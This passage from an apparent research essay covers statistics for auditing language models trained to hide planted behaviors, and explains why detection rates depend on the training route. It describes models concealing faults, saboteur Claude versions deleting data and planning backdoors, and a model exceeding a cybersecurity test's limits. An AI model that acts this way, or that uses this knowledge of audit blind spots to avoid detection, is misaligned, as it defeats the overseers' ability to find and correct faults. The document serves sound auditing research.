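No study here compares several tools across model sizes within one family while holding the behavior, its strength and the training route fixed. The Qwen3 family, which runs from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, would suit such a study, and AuditBench's training data is public. Researchers could train the same behaviors into four or five sizes by SDF and by TD, with and without KTO concealment, and adjust the training until the expression rates matched. Very small models might fail to learn the subtler behaviors, which would limit the range of sizes.

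The rest of the fine-tuning is harder to hold constant. A rank-64 adapter for a square weight matrix trains a number of values equal to 1.6% of those in the matrix if it has 8,192 rows, but 6.3% if it has 2,048, so the same rank changes a small model proportionally more. This difference alone could affect the results. In Boëlle and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 1B, without the extra averaged examples, adapters trained and tested on rank-1 models averaged 3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.60 for those trained and tested on rank-64 models. Researchers could run the comparison once with equal ranks and once with equal fractions of trained values.

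Researchers would also have to retune the white-box tools for each model size, because AuditBench's autoencoder and logit lens read layer 50 and Qwen3-14B has only 40 layers.

It would be most informative to measure how the gap between training routes changes with model size. In AuditBench's 70B models, switching from training on documents to training on conversations lowers the log-odds of success by about 2.2 more for scaffolded text completion than for chat. If that extra drop were similar at 4 and 32 billion parameters, findings about training routes from small models would be a reasonable guide to larger ones, but if it changed a lot, researchers would have to repeat the comparison at the size they cared about.

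Testing a stronger investigator requires no new models. Running chat and scaffolded text completion 16 times each on every one of the 56 AuditBench models takes 1,792 audits. Claude Haiku 4.5 should still write the inputs for text completion, so that only the investigator changes.

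## How to test audit results for invariance

So far, researchers have mostly compared training routes by their average detection rates. Averages alone can't show whether a tool's advantage depends on the route or on the few behaviors that researchers happened to choose. Researchers need to design audits that can separate the two, then fit a statistical model with separate terms for tools, routes, behaviors and individual models.

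### Planning the audits

Researchers should train every behavior by every route and audit every resulting model with every tool. AuditBench has this crossed design, but only one training run per combination of behavior and route. If the SDF version of a model is unusually easy to audit, the cause could be the documents or something peculiar to that run. More runs would help separate these causes, preferably with newly generated data, because regenerating the data changed the scores of Szablewski and colleagues' submarine models.

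Researchers also have to match the models' expression rates, or measure them precisely enough to adjust for them. Sheshadri and colleagues scored each model on 50 scenarios. If a model's true rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is 10 points. With the 435 prompts that Szablewski and colleagues used, the standard error for one model falls to 2.4 points.

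Some models will fail to learn their intended behavior, as did six of the 13 that Kane and colleagues checked. Researchers who drop such a model should also drop the models trained to have the same behavior by other routes. Otherwise, they will compare the routes on different sets of behaviors.

The design also needs models without any hidden behavior. AuditBench has none, so its detection rates don't show how often the agent would have named the right behavior even if it hadn't been trained into the model. The agent makes ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the quirks Llama already had. Chat models often flatter people, so an agent auditing an ordinary Llama might well include flattery among its guesses.

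These control models should go through the same routes as the others. Researchers could generate 40,000 documents that describe PRISM-4 as an ordinary assistant for SDF, and use 6,000 ordinary conversations for TD. They would then train both kinds of control to deny a behavior the models never had. The judge can compare each control audit's guesses with all 14 behaviors, so one set of audits gives 14 false-match rates for every tool and route.

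If false matches occur independently of real detections, a false-match rate $c$ gives

$$P_{\text{observed}} = c + (1-c)\,P_{\text{real}}.$$

With $c = 20\%$, an observed rate of 60% corresponds to a real rate of 50%. Test designers make the same correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions, and Dhar and colleagues include it in their most elaborate model.

Instead of running extra audits, researchers can compare the guesses about one model with the behavior of another. Similarly, Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise in their scores by applying the judge for each behavior to models with other behaviors.

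Finally, each tool needs several runs on each model, because the agent's success varies from run to run. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace ran each tool five times per model, dropped the highest and lowest scores, and averaged the rest. Dropping the extremes makes the average steadier, but researchers fitting a statistical model should keep every run, because they need the variation to calculate margins of error.

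### A model with tool × route terms

Let $P_{it}$ be the probability that a run with tool $t$ identifies the behavior of model $i$, which has behavior $b$ and training route $r$. A suitable mixed-effects logistic model is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P_{it} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_r + \gamma_{tr} + u_b + w_i + s_{it}.$$

One tool and one route serve as the reference. In AuditBench, these could be chat alone and SDF with SFT concealment.

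| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Log-odds of success with chat on the reference route |
| $\alpha_t$ | Advantage of tool $t$ over chat on the reference route |
| $\beta_r$ | Change in chat's log-odds on route $r$ |
| $\gamma_{tr}$ | Change in tool $t$'s advantage over chat on route $r$ |
| $u_b$ | How easy behavior $b$ is to find on any route |
| $w_i$ | How easy this individual model is, given its behavior and route |
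| $s_{it}$ | How well tool $t$ happens to suit this individual model |

If every $\gamma_{tr}$ is zero, changing the route makes all tools better or worse by the same amount in log-odds. Any nonzero $\gamma_{tr}$ is differential functioning.

The terms with Greek letters are fixed effects, so researchers estimate a value for each particular tool and route. The other three are random effects, which treat the behaviors and models as samples from larger populations. For these, researchers mainly estimate how much the effects vary. This is a standard technique in evaluations of AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, gives each scientific paper its own random baseline when comparing AI and human reviewers.

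Leaving out $s_{it}$ would make the results look much more certain than they are. Suppose text completion happens to suit the SDF version of one model. That chance match would help all 16 runs of text completion on that model. Without $s_{it}$, the analysis would count those runs as 16 independent pieces of evidence that text completion works better on SDF models.

To test the tool × route terms together, researchers fit the model with and without them and calculate $2(L_1 - L_0)$, where $L_1$ and $L_0$ are the maximum log-likelihoods of the larger and smaller models. If the terms are all zero, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are terms. AuditBench would have 36 terms (12 additional tools × three other routes). The approximation is rough with only 14 behaviors, so it is safer to simulate many datasets from the smaller model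 and count how often their statistic is at least as large as the real one.

If the expression rates don't match, researchers can add a term $\lambda_t x_i$, where $x_i$ is the expression rate of model $i$. The coefficient $\lambda_t$ needs a separate value for each tool. If a strong behavior helps text completion more than chat, and SDF models have stronger behaviors, a shared coefficient would leave part of that difference in $\gamma_{tr}$.

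Psychometricians call this kind of model an *explanatory item response model*, because it uses known characteristics to explain abilities and difficulties. The sum $\beta_r + u_b + w_i$ is the latent quantity $\theta_i$, and $-(\mu + \alpha_t)$ is the difficulty of the tool. The model assumes that every tool has the same discrimination. Researchers can relax this assumption by multiplying $\theta_i$ by a separate $a_t$ for each tool. They should then check whether the $\gamma$ effects remain, because a difference in discrimination can look like a tool × route effect.

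Two older tests examine one item at a time. One of them, the logistic-regression test, predicts success on an item from a pupil's total score, her group, and the product of score and group. If group still helps predict success among pupils with the same total score, the item functions differently across groups. In an audit, the total score would be a model's results with all the other tools.

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts pupils into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. For band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the successes and failures on route 1, $C_s$ and $D_s$ those on route 2, and $N_s$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

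$$\frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}.$$

Suppose a tool succeeds on easier models in 80 of 100 runs for route 1 and 60 of 100 for route 2. On harder models, it succeeds in 40 of 100 and 20 of 100. The odds ratio is 2.7 in both bands, so the estimate that combines the two bands' ratios is also 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no differential functioning.

These tests suit school data better than audit data. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (El-Hamamsy, Zapata-Cáceres and colleagues, 2023) used both, along with a third, to check a 25-question test for differences between boys and girls. Its data from 2,709 pupils were enough to fill many score bands, whereas AuditBench has only 28 SDF models and 28 TD models. The Mantel-Haenszel formula would also count 16 runs on one model as 16 different models.

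### The closest published analyses

No published study appears to have fitted a model with tool × route terms to audit results. The closest, *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), tested whether extra material helps Petri's auditor bring out bad behavior in coding tasks. The auditor received a real codebase, transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, or nothing extra. Three judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10.

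Slater and colleagues fitted a version of the logistic model for ordered scores, with terms for the material, the pair of auditor and target, and the interaction between them. For sycophancy, the material had no clear effect on average ($p = 0.095$), but its effect clearly depended on the pair ($p = 0.001$). With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 3.6 when the target was Grok 4.5 and by 0.28 when it was DeepSeek V4 Flash, two large and opposite effects that did not show in the average.

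The study also shows why random effects matter. For reward hacking, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25 (95% confidence interval 12 to 49). But when Slater and colleagues switched to another team's scenarios for the same behavior, the effect disappeared. The interval had covered variation between audits of one scenario, but not between scenarios. An interval based on 16 runs of each AuditBench model would have the same weakness if the analysis ignored differences between behaviors. Slater and colleagues didn't plant any behaviors, so their study has no training routes to compare.

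Wang, Bau and Wallace's Pando experiment had a suitable design, with 80 rules, two training methods and nine tools. But they analyzed each tool separately, which can't show whether two tools differ. The logit lens improved as a model's chat quality recovered, with a standardized coefficient of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.58). The coefficient for the sparse autoencoder was 0.18 (−0.08 to 0.45). Only the logit lens interval excludes zero, but the intervals overlap so much that both tools may have benefited equally. A joint model of both tools would test the difference directly.

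Fitting such a model is practical. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a Bayesian mixed model fitted to 29,923 successes and failures by AI agents, covering 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and nine benchmarks. The mixed model includes terms for how well particular AI models suit particular benchmarks and scaffolds. These terms can change a ranking even if each AI model's average stays the same.

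### An example from AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues published the results for each model and tool as a chart and give exact counts for only a few combinations. The group averages are enough for a rough estimate of one tool × route effect, that of scaffolded text completion. On SDF models with SFT, it raises the detection rate from 40.2% to 86.6%. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.866/0.134}{0.402/0.598} \approx 9.6.$$

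On TD models with KTO, no tool beats chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The odds ratio over chat is therefore at most 1.13 if chat succeeds in 20% of runs there, and at most 1.10 if it succeeds in 35%. This makes text completion's advantage, as an odds ratio, at least 8.5 times as large on the easiest group as on the hardest. In the statistical model above, $\gamma_{tr}$ would be about −2.1 or lower.

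Chat's log-odds fall by 0.2 to 1.0 over the same range of baselines, so the route affects text completion's advantage at least twice as much as it affects chat. But the comparison varies both the training data and the concealment method, so it can't show how much each contributes.

An odds ratio calculated from averages also differs from the odds ratio for an individual model. Suppose a tool multiplies the odds of success by 9 on every model. It raises a hard model from 10% to 50% and an easy one from 90% to 98.8%, so the average rises from 50% to 74.4%, an odds ratio of only 2.9. A tool with the same effect on every model could therefore appear to help more on one route than another if the models on one route vary more in difficulty. To check for this, researchers need the results for each model. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and evaluation code, so others can rerun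 the audits to get these results.

### Why 224 runs count as about 19

Runs on the same model tend to agree, so the 224 runs that each tool has on each group of models contain much less information than 224 independent runs would. With $m$ runs per model and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho = 0.7$, then $D = 1 + 15 \times 0.7 = 11.5$, and 224 runs are worth about 19 independent ones.

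A correlation that high is plausible. If the agent finds five behaviors in 15 of 16 runs each, seven in one of 16, and two in half the runs, the correlation is about 0.65. Several counts that Sheshadri and colleagues report are similarly extreme, such as 1, 14 and 15 out of 16. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes the beta-binomial model as a way to study repeated evaluations of one system. It can represent this pattern because it allows each audited model a different success rate, and with a high correlation most of those rates lie near 0% or 100%.

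With the design effect, the 95% confidence interval for text completion's odds ratio of 9.6 is about 2 to 47. It would be about 6 to 15 if the runs were independent. Assuming a 25% baseline on TD models with KTO and the full 2.1-point gain, the ratio of the two routes' odds ratios is 8.6, with an interval of about 1 to 73.

That last interval is probably too wide, because the calculation treats the four groups of runs as unrelated even though both tools audit the same models and the same 14 behaviors appear on both routes. A simple paired test uses this overlap. For each behavior, researchers subtract text completion's gain over chat on one route from its gain on the other, then count how many of the 14 differences favor the same route. If the route made no difference, 12 or more differences would favor the same route only 1.3% of the time.

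Behaviors that chat always finds on both routes don't help this test, because no tool can improve on 100%. If there are four such behaviors, only ten remain, and at least nine of those have to agree for a significant result.

More runs per model would hardly improve the precision. With $\rho = 0.7$, four runs on each of 14 models give as much information as 18 independent runs, and even an unlimited number would give only as much as 20. If researchers instead spread 224 runs over 56 behaviors, with four runs each, they would get as much information as from 72 independent runs. They should therefore spend additional money on training new behaviors before auditing the same ones again.

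### Choosing an anchor tool

The model above measures every tool against chat, so chat is the anchor by default. Suppose chat loses one unit of log-odds on TD models and the other 12 tools lose nothing. The fitted model will have a route effect of −1 and a tool × route term of +1 for every other tool, even though only chat changed. The choice of anchor doesn't affect the joint test of all the tool × route terms, because that test depends only on whether the tools changed by different amounts. Researchers need an anchor when they want to say which tools changed.

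Any of the tools might change, even chat, which can benefit if a model readily describes itself.

One way around this is to assume that the average tool stays the same, but that can create false gains. If the three scaffolded tools each lose 2 units and the other ten don't change, the ten will appear to gain almost half a unit each. Dhar and colleagues instead chose as anchors the quarter of test questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages, which gave them about 60 mathematics questions. A quarter of AuditBench's tools is only three, and three tools could easily look stable because they changed together.

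Other methods look for the explanation with the fewest differences between groups. The alignment method, which Leitgöb and colleagues review, assumes that most parameters are the same in every group. Regularized models penalize each difference, which shrinks small ones to zero unless the data strongly support them. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) cites earlier work that uses such penalties to select anchors. These methods suit a long school test with a few bad questions much better than a small set of tools whose results may all depend on the training route.

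A better solution is to build an anchor whose result depends only on the model's behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace already have one for Pando. One of their nine methods is a lookup that predicts each new decision from the most similar of the ten known decisions, without using a language model. If two models follow the same rule equally well, the lookup should do equally well on both, however researchers trained them.

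For AuditBench, a comparable anchor would be an agent that only reads a fixed set of ordinary replies from each model, with a known share showing the behavior. If people confirmed that the behavior was equally obvious in replies from both training routes, it would be easier to attribute any difference between this agent and other tools to those tools. Writing style might still differ between the routes, so the anchor would be imperfect.

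### Detection rates near zero

A tool can appear to lose its advantage because the models have become so hard to audit that even a large improvement in the odds of finding a behavior barely raises the average success rate. Suppose that on TD models with KTO, chat always finds four of the 14 behaviors and finds each of the other ten less than about once in 280 runs. Text completion could then multiply the odds by 9.6 on each model and still raise the average by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

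AuditBench has 160 chat runs on ten such models, so even zero successes wouldn't rule this out. It would mean behaviors the models show openly on suitable prompts almost never come up in an investigation. A real loss of text completion's advantage seems more likely, but the averages can't prove it.

Slater and colleagues had the same problem. Two of their four pairs scored close to the minimum for reward hacking even without the codebase, so those pairs couldn't show whether the codebase lowers the score. Researchers can avoid scores this close to the minimum by giving the agent more time or a hint about the general subject, as long as they do so on every route.

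Floors also make models harder to fit, because if a tool never succeeds on a route, the best-fitting estimate of its log-odds is minus infinity. Bayesian models, like the one in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, avoid this by pulling estimates for tool-route combinations with little data toward the overall pattern. Those estimates then depend partly on the assumption that these combinations resemble the rest, so researchers should report which ones had few or no successes.

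### Too few tools and too many comparisons

Factor analysis, the usual way to test the levels of invariance in questionnaires, relies on the correlations between items. AuditBench's 13 tool configurations have 78 pairwise correlations, but each training route has only 14 models to estimate them from. If two tools had a correlation of 0.5 across 14 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.81. That interval is too wide to show whether the tools measure one thing or several.

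Researchers who want to study a single tool have even fewer options. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) presents a method for questionnaires with only one item. The method relies on how answers spread over an ordered scale, so it would need graded audit results, not just successes and failures. It also can't distinguish a change in that spread from a change in the item's discrimination, and its developer advises against using it when several items are available.

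There are too few tools for factor analysis, but testing each of the 36 tool × route terms separately can still produce false alarms. At the 5% level, researchers would expect about two significant results even if every term were zero. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%.

The joint test should therefore come first. If it is significant, researchers can test individual terms with a correction for multiple comparisons. The Holm method, which Slater and colleagues used for their main comparisons, limits the chance of making any false claim. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Dhar and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false claims among all those reported, and so misses fewer real effects. Researchers who care mainly about one tool can avoid most of the loss of statistical power from correction by naming that tool before they see the results.

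### Judges whose errors depend on the route

Suppose the agent is right in half of its runs on both SDF and TD models, but the judge recognizes 95% of correct guesses about SDF models and only 80% of those about TD models. The reported detection rates would be 47.5% and 40%, a difference of 0.3 in log-odds caused by the judge's errors rather than the tools.

If the judge makes these errors equally with every tool, they mostly end up in the route term $\beta_r$. Errors that depend on both the tool and the route can produce a false tool × route effect, which could happen with text completion on SDF models. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the training documents from the same description of the behavior that the judge compares with the agent's guesses. An agent that repeats a sentence from a completed document may therefore give a guess that almost exactly matches the description's wording.

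Several judges are better than one, but they may share the same bias. In the study by Slater and colleagues, three judges agreed moderately on the behavior scores (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). To measure bias directly, people could grade a random sample of guesses from every combination of tool and route, without knowing which combination each came from. Researchers can then correct the detection rates or at least check whether the judge's errors are large enough to explain the effect.

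### Showing that a tool works equally well

A non-significant tool × route term doesn't show that a tool is invariant, since the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The interval from 1 to 73 implies a crude standard error of about 1.1 in log-odds. With a standard error that large, researchers would usually miss a true log-odds difference of 1, which is enough to change a detection rate from 50% to 73%.

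With large samples, a test can reject invariance because of trivial differences. Leitgöb and colleagues note that the chi-squared test in factor analysis is sensitive to sample size and often too strict. Approximate methods instead allow between-group differences that are too small to matter in practice.

In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest difference they would ignore before the study begins. They then conclude that a tool works equally well on two training routes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. An odds ratio of 1.5 in either direction might be a sensible limit, since it corresponds to a change in success rate from 50% to 60%.

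The Bayesian version uses a *region of practical equivalence*. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a comparison of ways to combine human and AI judgments, sets this region at differences of up to one percentage point in either direction. This limit would be far too strict for AuditBench, where one point is about two runs out of 224. Limits in percentage points are also unsuitable when success rates are near zero. A tool that succeeds in 1% of runs on one route and 3% on another would easily pass under a wider limit, although its odds of success differ by a factor of about three.

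Demonstrating equivalence takes many more behaviors than detecting a large difference. If the crude standard error is right and a tool works equally well on both routes, researchers would need nearly 900 behaviors for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a limit of 1.5, or about 120 with a limit of 3. A paired analysis might reduce these numbers considerably, but AuditBench's 14 behaviors would probably still be too few. Researchers can therefore use AuditBench to detect that a tool depends heavily on the training route, but not to rule out such dependence.

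## What uneven tool performance means for the claims an audit supports

A tool's dependence on how a behavior was trained into the model hardly matters once an auditor has found the behavior and confirmed it. It matters most when an auditor has found nothing and wants to call the model safe.

### Comparing tools and comparing models

The claim that one tool beats another is fairly modest, because it holds even if both do worse on a harder training route, by different amounts, as long as the better one stays ahead. In AuditBench, even this claim fails for white-box tools compared with chat. On average they beat chat on SDF models with SFT concealment but lose to it on both groups with KTO, so any claim about whether they help has to name the group.

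The claim "This tool finds 58% of hidden behaviors" holds only if the detection rate is the same on every training route, or if the benchmark contains the routes in the same proportions as the models that auditors will meet. Scaffolded text completion reached 58% in a suite where half the models were trained with SDF and half with TD. Its rate was about 85% on the SDF models and about 31% on the TD models. With three SDF models for every TD model, its average would have been 71%, and with the proportions reversed, 45%.

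The claim that one model is harder to audit than another compares two levels of $\theta$, so it requires scalar invariance. Which group of AuditBench models is hardest already differs between introspection adapters and the investigator agent. A researcher can avoid this problem by naming the tool, but the claim then applies only to that tool.

### When the auditor finds something

An auditor can confirm a behavior even if the tool that suggested it doesn't work equally well across training methods. Suppose text completion produces a fake news article about a chatbot that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The auditor then sends the model one research proposal 40 times, half of them as an Anthropic researcher and half as someone from another company. If the supposed Anthropic researcher gets only praise and the other person gets ordinary criticism, the model has the behavior. Text completion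 might have missed the same behavior in a model trained another way, but that doesn't affect this finding, because the auditor used the tool only to decide what to test.

The auditor has to confirm a suspected fault by observing what the model does. The model's description of itself isn't enough, because models under honesty steering report faults they don't have. The auditor should also try the same prompts on a comparable model, since a fault like flattery may be common to all such models.

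Whether tools work equally well across training methods matters when auditors compare the number of bad behaviors they find in different models. If they confirm three in one model and one in another, all four findings are sound, but the difference may only mean that the tools work better on behaviors trained the way the first model's were.

### When the auditor finds nothing

Suppose that a model has a hidden behavior with probability $p$ before the audit, that the audit would detect such a behavior with probability $d$, and that there are no false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has a hidden behavior despite a clean audit is

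$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Here is what remains of a 10% prior at three detection rates from AuditBench:

| Source of the detection rate | Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion on SDF models with SFT | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average tool on SDF models with SFT | 51.3% | 5.1% |
| Average tool on TD models with KTO | 22.2% | 8.0% |

A clean audit can thus reduce the risk almost sevenfold or barely change it. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% would take a detection rate of 91%, higher than the best of these rates.

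Each rate describes one short run by a small investigator model, and a real audit is much longer. But repeating a run helps less than it would if the runs were independent. With text completion and an equal chance of either kind of training data, one run that finds nothing leaves a 4.5% chance that the model has a hidden behavior. A second such run would lower this to 1.9% if it were independent of the first. However, if a model that passed the first run does have a hidden behavior, there is an 82% chance that it resembles the TD models, on which text completion usually fails. The second run therefore lowers the chance only to 2.7%, and the true figure is higher still because models within each group also differ.

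### Weights that nobody knows

The detection rate in the formula is really an average over routes,

$$d = \sum_r w_r d_r,$$

where $d_r$ is the detection rate on route $r$. The weight $w_r$ is the probability that a hidden behavior, if there is one, is as hard to find as those trained in by that route. For text completion, the answer changes with the weights as follows:

| Weight on TD | Weight on SDF | Probability after one clean run |
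|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.6% |

AuditBench provides detection rates for different training configurations but can't establish how much weight to give each one, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows which configuration best matches how hard future models will be to audit.

An auditor who doesn't want to guess which route was used can base a worst-case claim on the lowest detection rate across the tested routes, such as "if this model had one of these 14 behaviors, trained in by any of these four routes, we would have found it at least 25% of the time." But the true rate could plausibly be as low as 11%, because the 224 runs cover only 14 behaviors and give about as much information as 19 independent runs. At that rate, a clean run would lower the probability of a hidden behavior only from the original 10% to 9.0%.

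That claim is very weak, and it still covers only the training routes that someone has tested. If a real behavior came from a route on which the tool never works, the clean audit would leave the 10% unchanged.

Judging tools by their worst case can also change which one looks best. Suppose one tool finds 85% of behaviors trained in by an easy route and 30% of those trained in by a hard one, while another finds 50% on both. The first has the higher average, but in the worst case a clean result from it leaves a 7.2% chance that the model has a hidden behavior, compared with 5.3% for the second.

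### False alarms

So far the calculation has assumed that auditors never accuse a model without a hidden behavior. If they do so with probability $f$, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden behavior by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

With $d = 22.2\%$ and $f = 30\%$, this ratio is above 1 because the auditor flags models without the hidden behavior more often than models with it. The "clean" result would therefore raise the probability from 10% to 11%.

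AuditBench can't provide $f$, because it has no models without a hidden behavior and its investigator agent can't report that a model is clean. Using AuditBench's detection rates in the formula requires assuming that someone checks all ten of the agent's guesses and correctly rejects the wrong ones.

False alarms matter even more for an unconfirmed accusation. If the false-alarm rate $f$ is 10%, an accusation from a tool with an 86.6% detection rate raises the probability from 10% to only 49%. With a 22.2% detection rate, the probability rises to 20%.

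### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors now call this problem *spectrum bias*. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a diagnostic test can look excellent when researchers try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, then perform worse in ordinary practice, where the disease is milder and other illnesses resemble it.

Mark Lachs and colleagues gave an example in 1992 with the dipstick test for urinary tract infections. The test detected 92% of infections among patients whose symptoms already made an infection likely, but only 56% among the other patients. False alarms were also more common in the first group.

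SDF models resemble the very sick patients, because before concealment training they described their own fault in about half of their answers. Lachs and colleagues could grow bacteria from each patient's urine to find out who was really infected, and then measure how well the dipstick worked on the kind of patient a doctor actually sees. Auditors can't do the same for ordinary models, because they have no such reference test.

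### An audit of three saboteurs

Anthropic has tested its audit procedure on models closer to the danger it worries about. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. To make the training data, they told a model to sabotage Anthropic, then removed the instructions and the private reasoning from the transcripts. The instructions for two of the saboteurs called for subtle sabotage, and one of those two was also trained on documents describing the sabotage and a motive for it. The instructions for the third called for as much damage as possible. Two other fine-tuned models, which hadn't learned to sabotage anything, served as controls.

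Petri tested all five models with about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the controls.

On its own, the automated agent found only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. In its notes on individual transcripts, it almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but these flags did not appear in the overall summary. The sabotage also barely changed scores averaged over thousands of transcripts. One of the two the agent missed was the saboteur trained partly on documents, so training on documents doesn't guarantee an easy audit.

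The choice of comparison also mattered. All three saboteurs scored clearly worse than the production version of Sonnet 4.5, so the agent could have caught them by comparing them with that model. But the controls also scored clearly worse than it, so the same comparison would have made them look suspicious too.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. This claim about clean results is sensibly limited to one kind of misbehavior. The evidence is thin, because an audit that catches only 40% of overt saboteurs would catch three out of three about 6% of the time. With the 10% prior, a clean result from such an audit would leave a 6.3% probability that the model is an overt saboteur.

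None of the saboteurs had learned to hide. Some stated their goal when the agent prefilled their answers, or in private reasoning that the agent read. Treutlein and colleagues warn that these methods may work only on models trained as these were. One saboteur continued the words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors", though the auditor didn't discover this during the game. The researchers' conclusion doesn't depend on such statements, since the auditor also found each saboteur doing actual damage.

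### Behaviors that no auditor planted

Politically censored models can be used to test audit tools, although nobody built them for that purpose. Chinese developers train their models not to speak freely about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently know the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, put 90 questions on 12 such subjects to two Qwen3 models and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

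Raw text completion was among the best methods, as it was on SDF models. The prompt was an imaginary analysis in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to give another. The method may have worked for the same reason in both cases. Qwen probably learned about Tiananmen from web documents and learned to censor the topic in its role as an assistant, so the censorship affects plain text less.

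Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked well in AuditBench with scaffolding, but Casademunt and colleagues found that it produced less honest answers than ordinary chat. One model wrote user messages that were too short to reveal anything. The other finished the user's message and then wrote another censored answer. The two studies used this tool differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how a ranking of tools from tests on model organisms can reverse on other models. Casademunt and colleagues also found no evidence that a sparse autoencoder helped.

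The smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts in ten ordinary answers to each question, and 73% after fine-tuning on general honesty data. Still, no method eliminated false answers.

Censored models are only partly natural, because their developers intended the censorship. They are also an easier target than an unknown behavior, since the auditor already knows what to ask about. The experiment therefore tests whether a tool can extract a known secret from a model, and leaves untested whether the tool can help an auditor discover that a secret exists.

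*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at oddities that nobody had intended. For example, Gemma 3 27B misreads a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts, but the error almost disappears if the function's parameters are called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". An agent read a transcript of each oddity and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would remove it. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, whichever of three model families the agent came from.

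This is probably because these oddities lack the trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Gemma's mistake comes from words that are already in the prompt, so nothing looks unusual. The tools usually described both the cause and the mistake but almost never connected the two.

This task differs from an audit because the agent already knows what the model did and only has to explain it. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behavior alone. This weakens a possible objection that such tools are meant to suggest ideas, not to judge them.

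### Which route does real misbehavior resemble?

Some models have misbehaved without anyone deliberately training them to. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

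None of AuditBench's training routes looks much like this. At a rate of nine in 43, an auditor who ran the same test ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem without any special tool. The hard part is thinking of the right test, as it is with contextual optimism, which an auditor will miss unless they pose as an Anthropic researcher.

Other misbehavior could arise in ways closer to the existing routes. Developers train models on a great deal of text about AI systems that misbehave, which is a little like SDF, and often on other models' answers, which is a little like TD. A tendency that arises while a developer turns a raw model into an assistant may most resemble one produced by integrated training. That would make auditing harder, since integrated models are hard to read with most white-box tools. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors from still earlier stages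 to be even harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learned.

Real behaviors probably come from several of these sources, so the weights should be spread over several routes, but there are far too few known cases to estimate the weights.

### How developers use audit results

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of the four supporting arguments relies on the models' alignment assessment. The others rely on how Anthropic trained these models, experience with earlier models, and experience with adversarially designed training processes.

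In the formula, those last three arguments lower $p$ and the assessment supplies $d$. This structure is reasonable, but it can hide a weak audit. If the prior is 1% and the detection rate is only 22.2%, an audit that finds nothing still leaves a probability of just 0.8%, and nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior. The report does list as a limitation that some misbehavior confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than expected.

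Outside reviewers can check such an argument more easily than a detection rate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for the evaluation nonprofit METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

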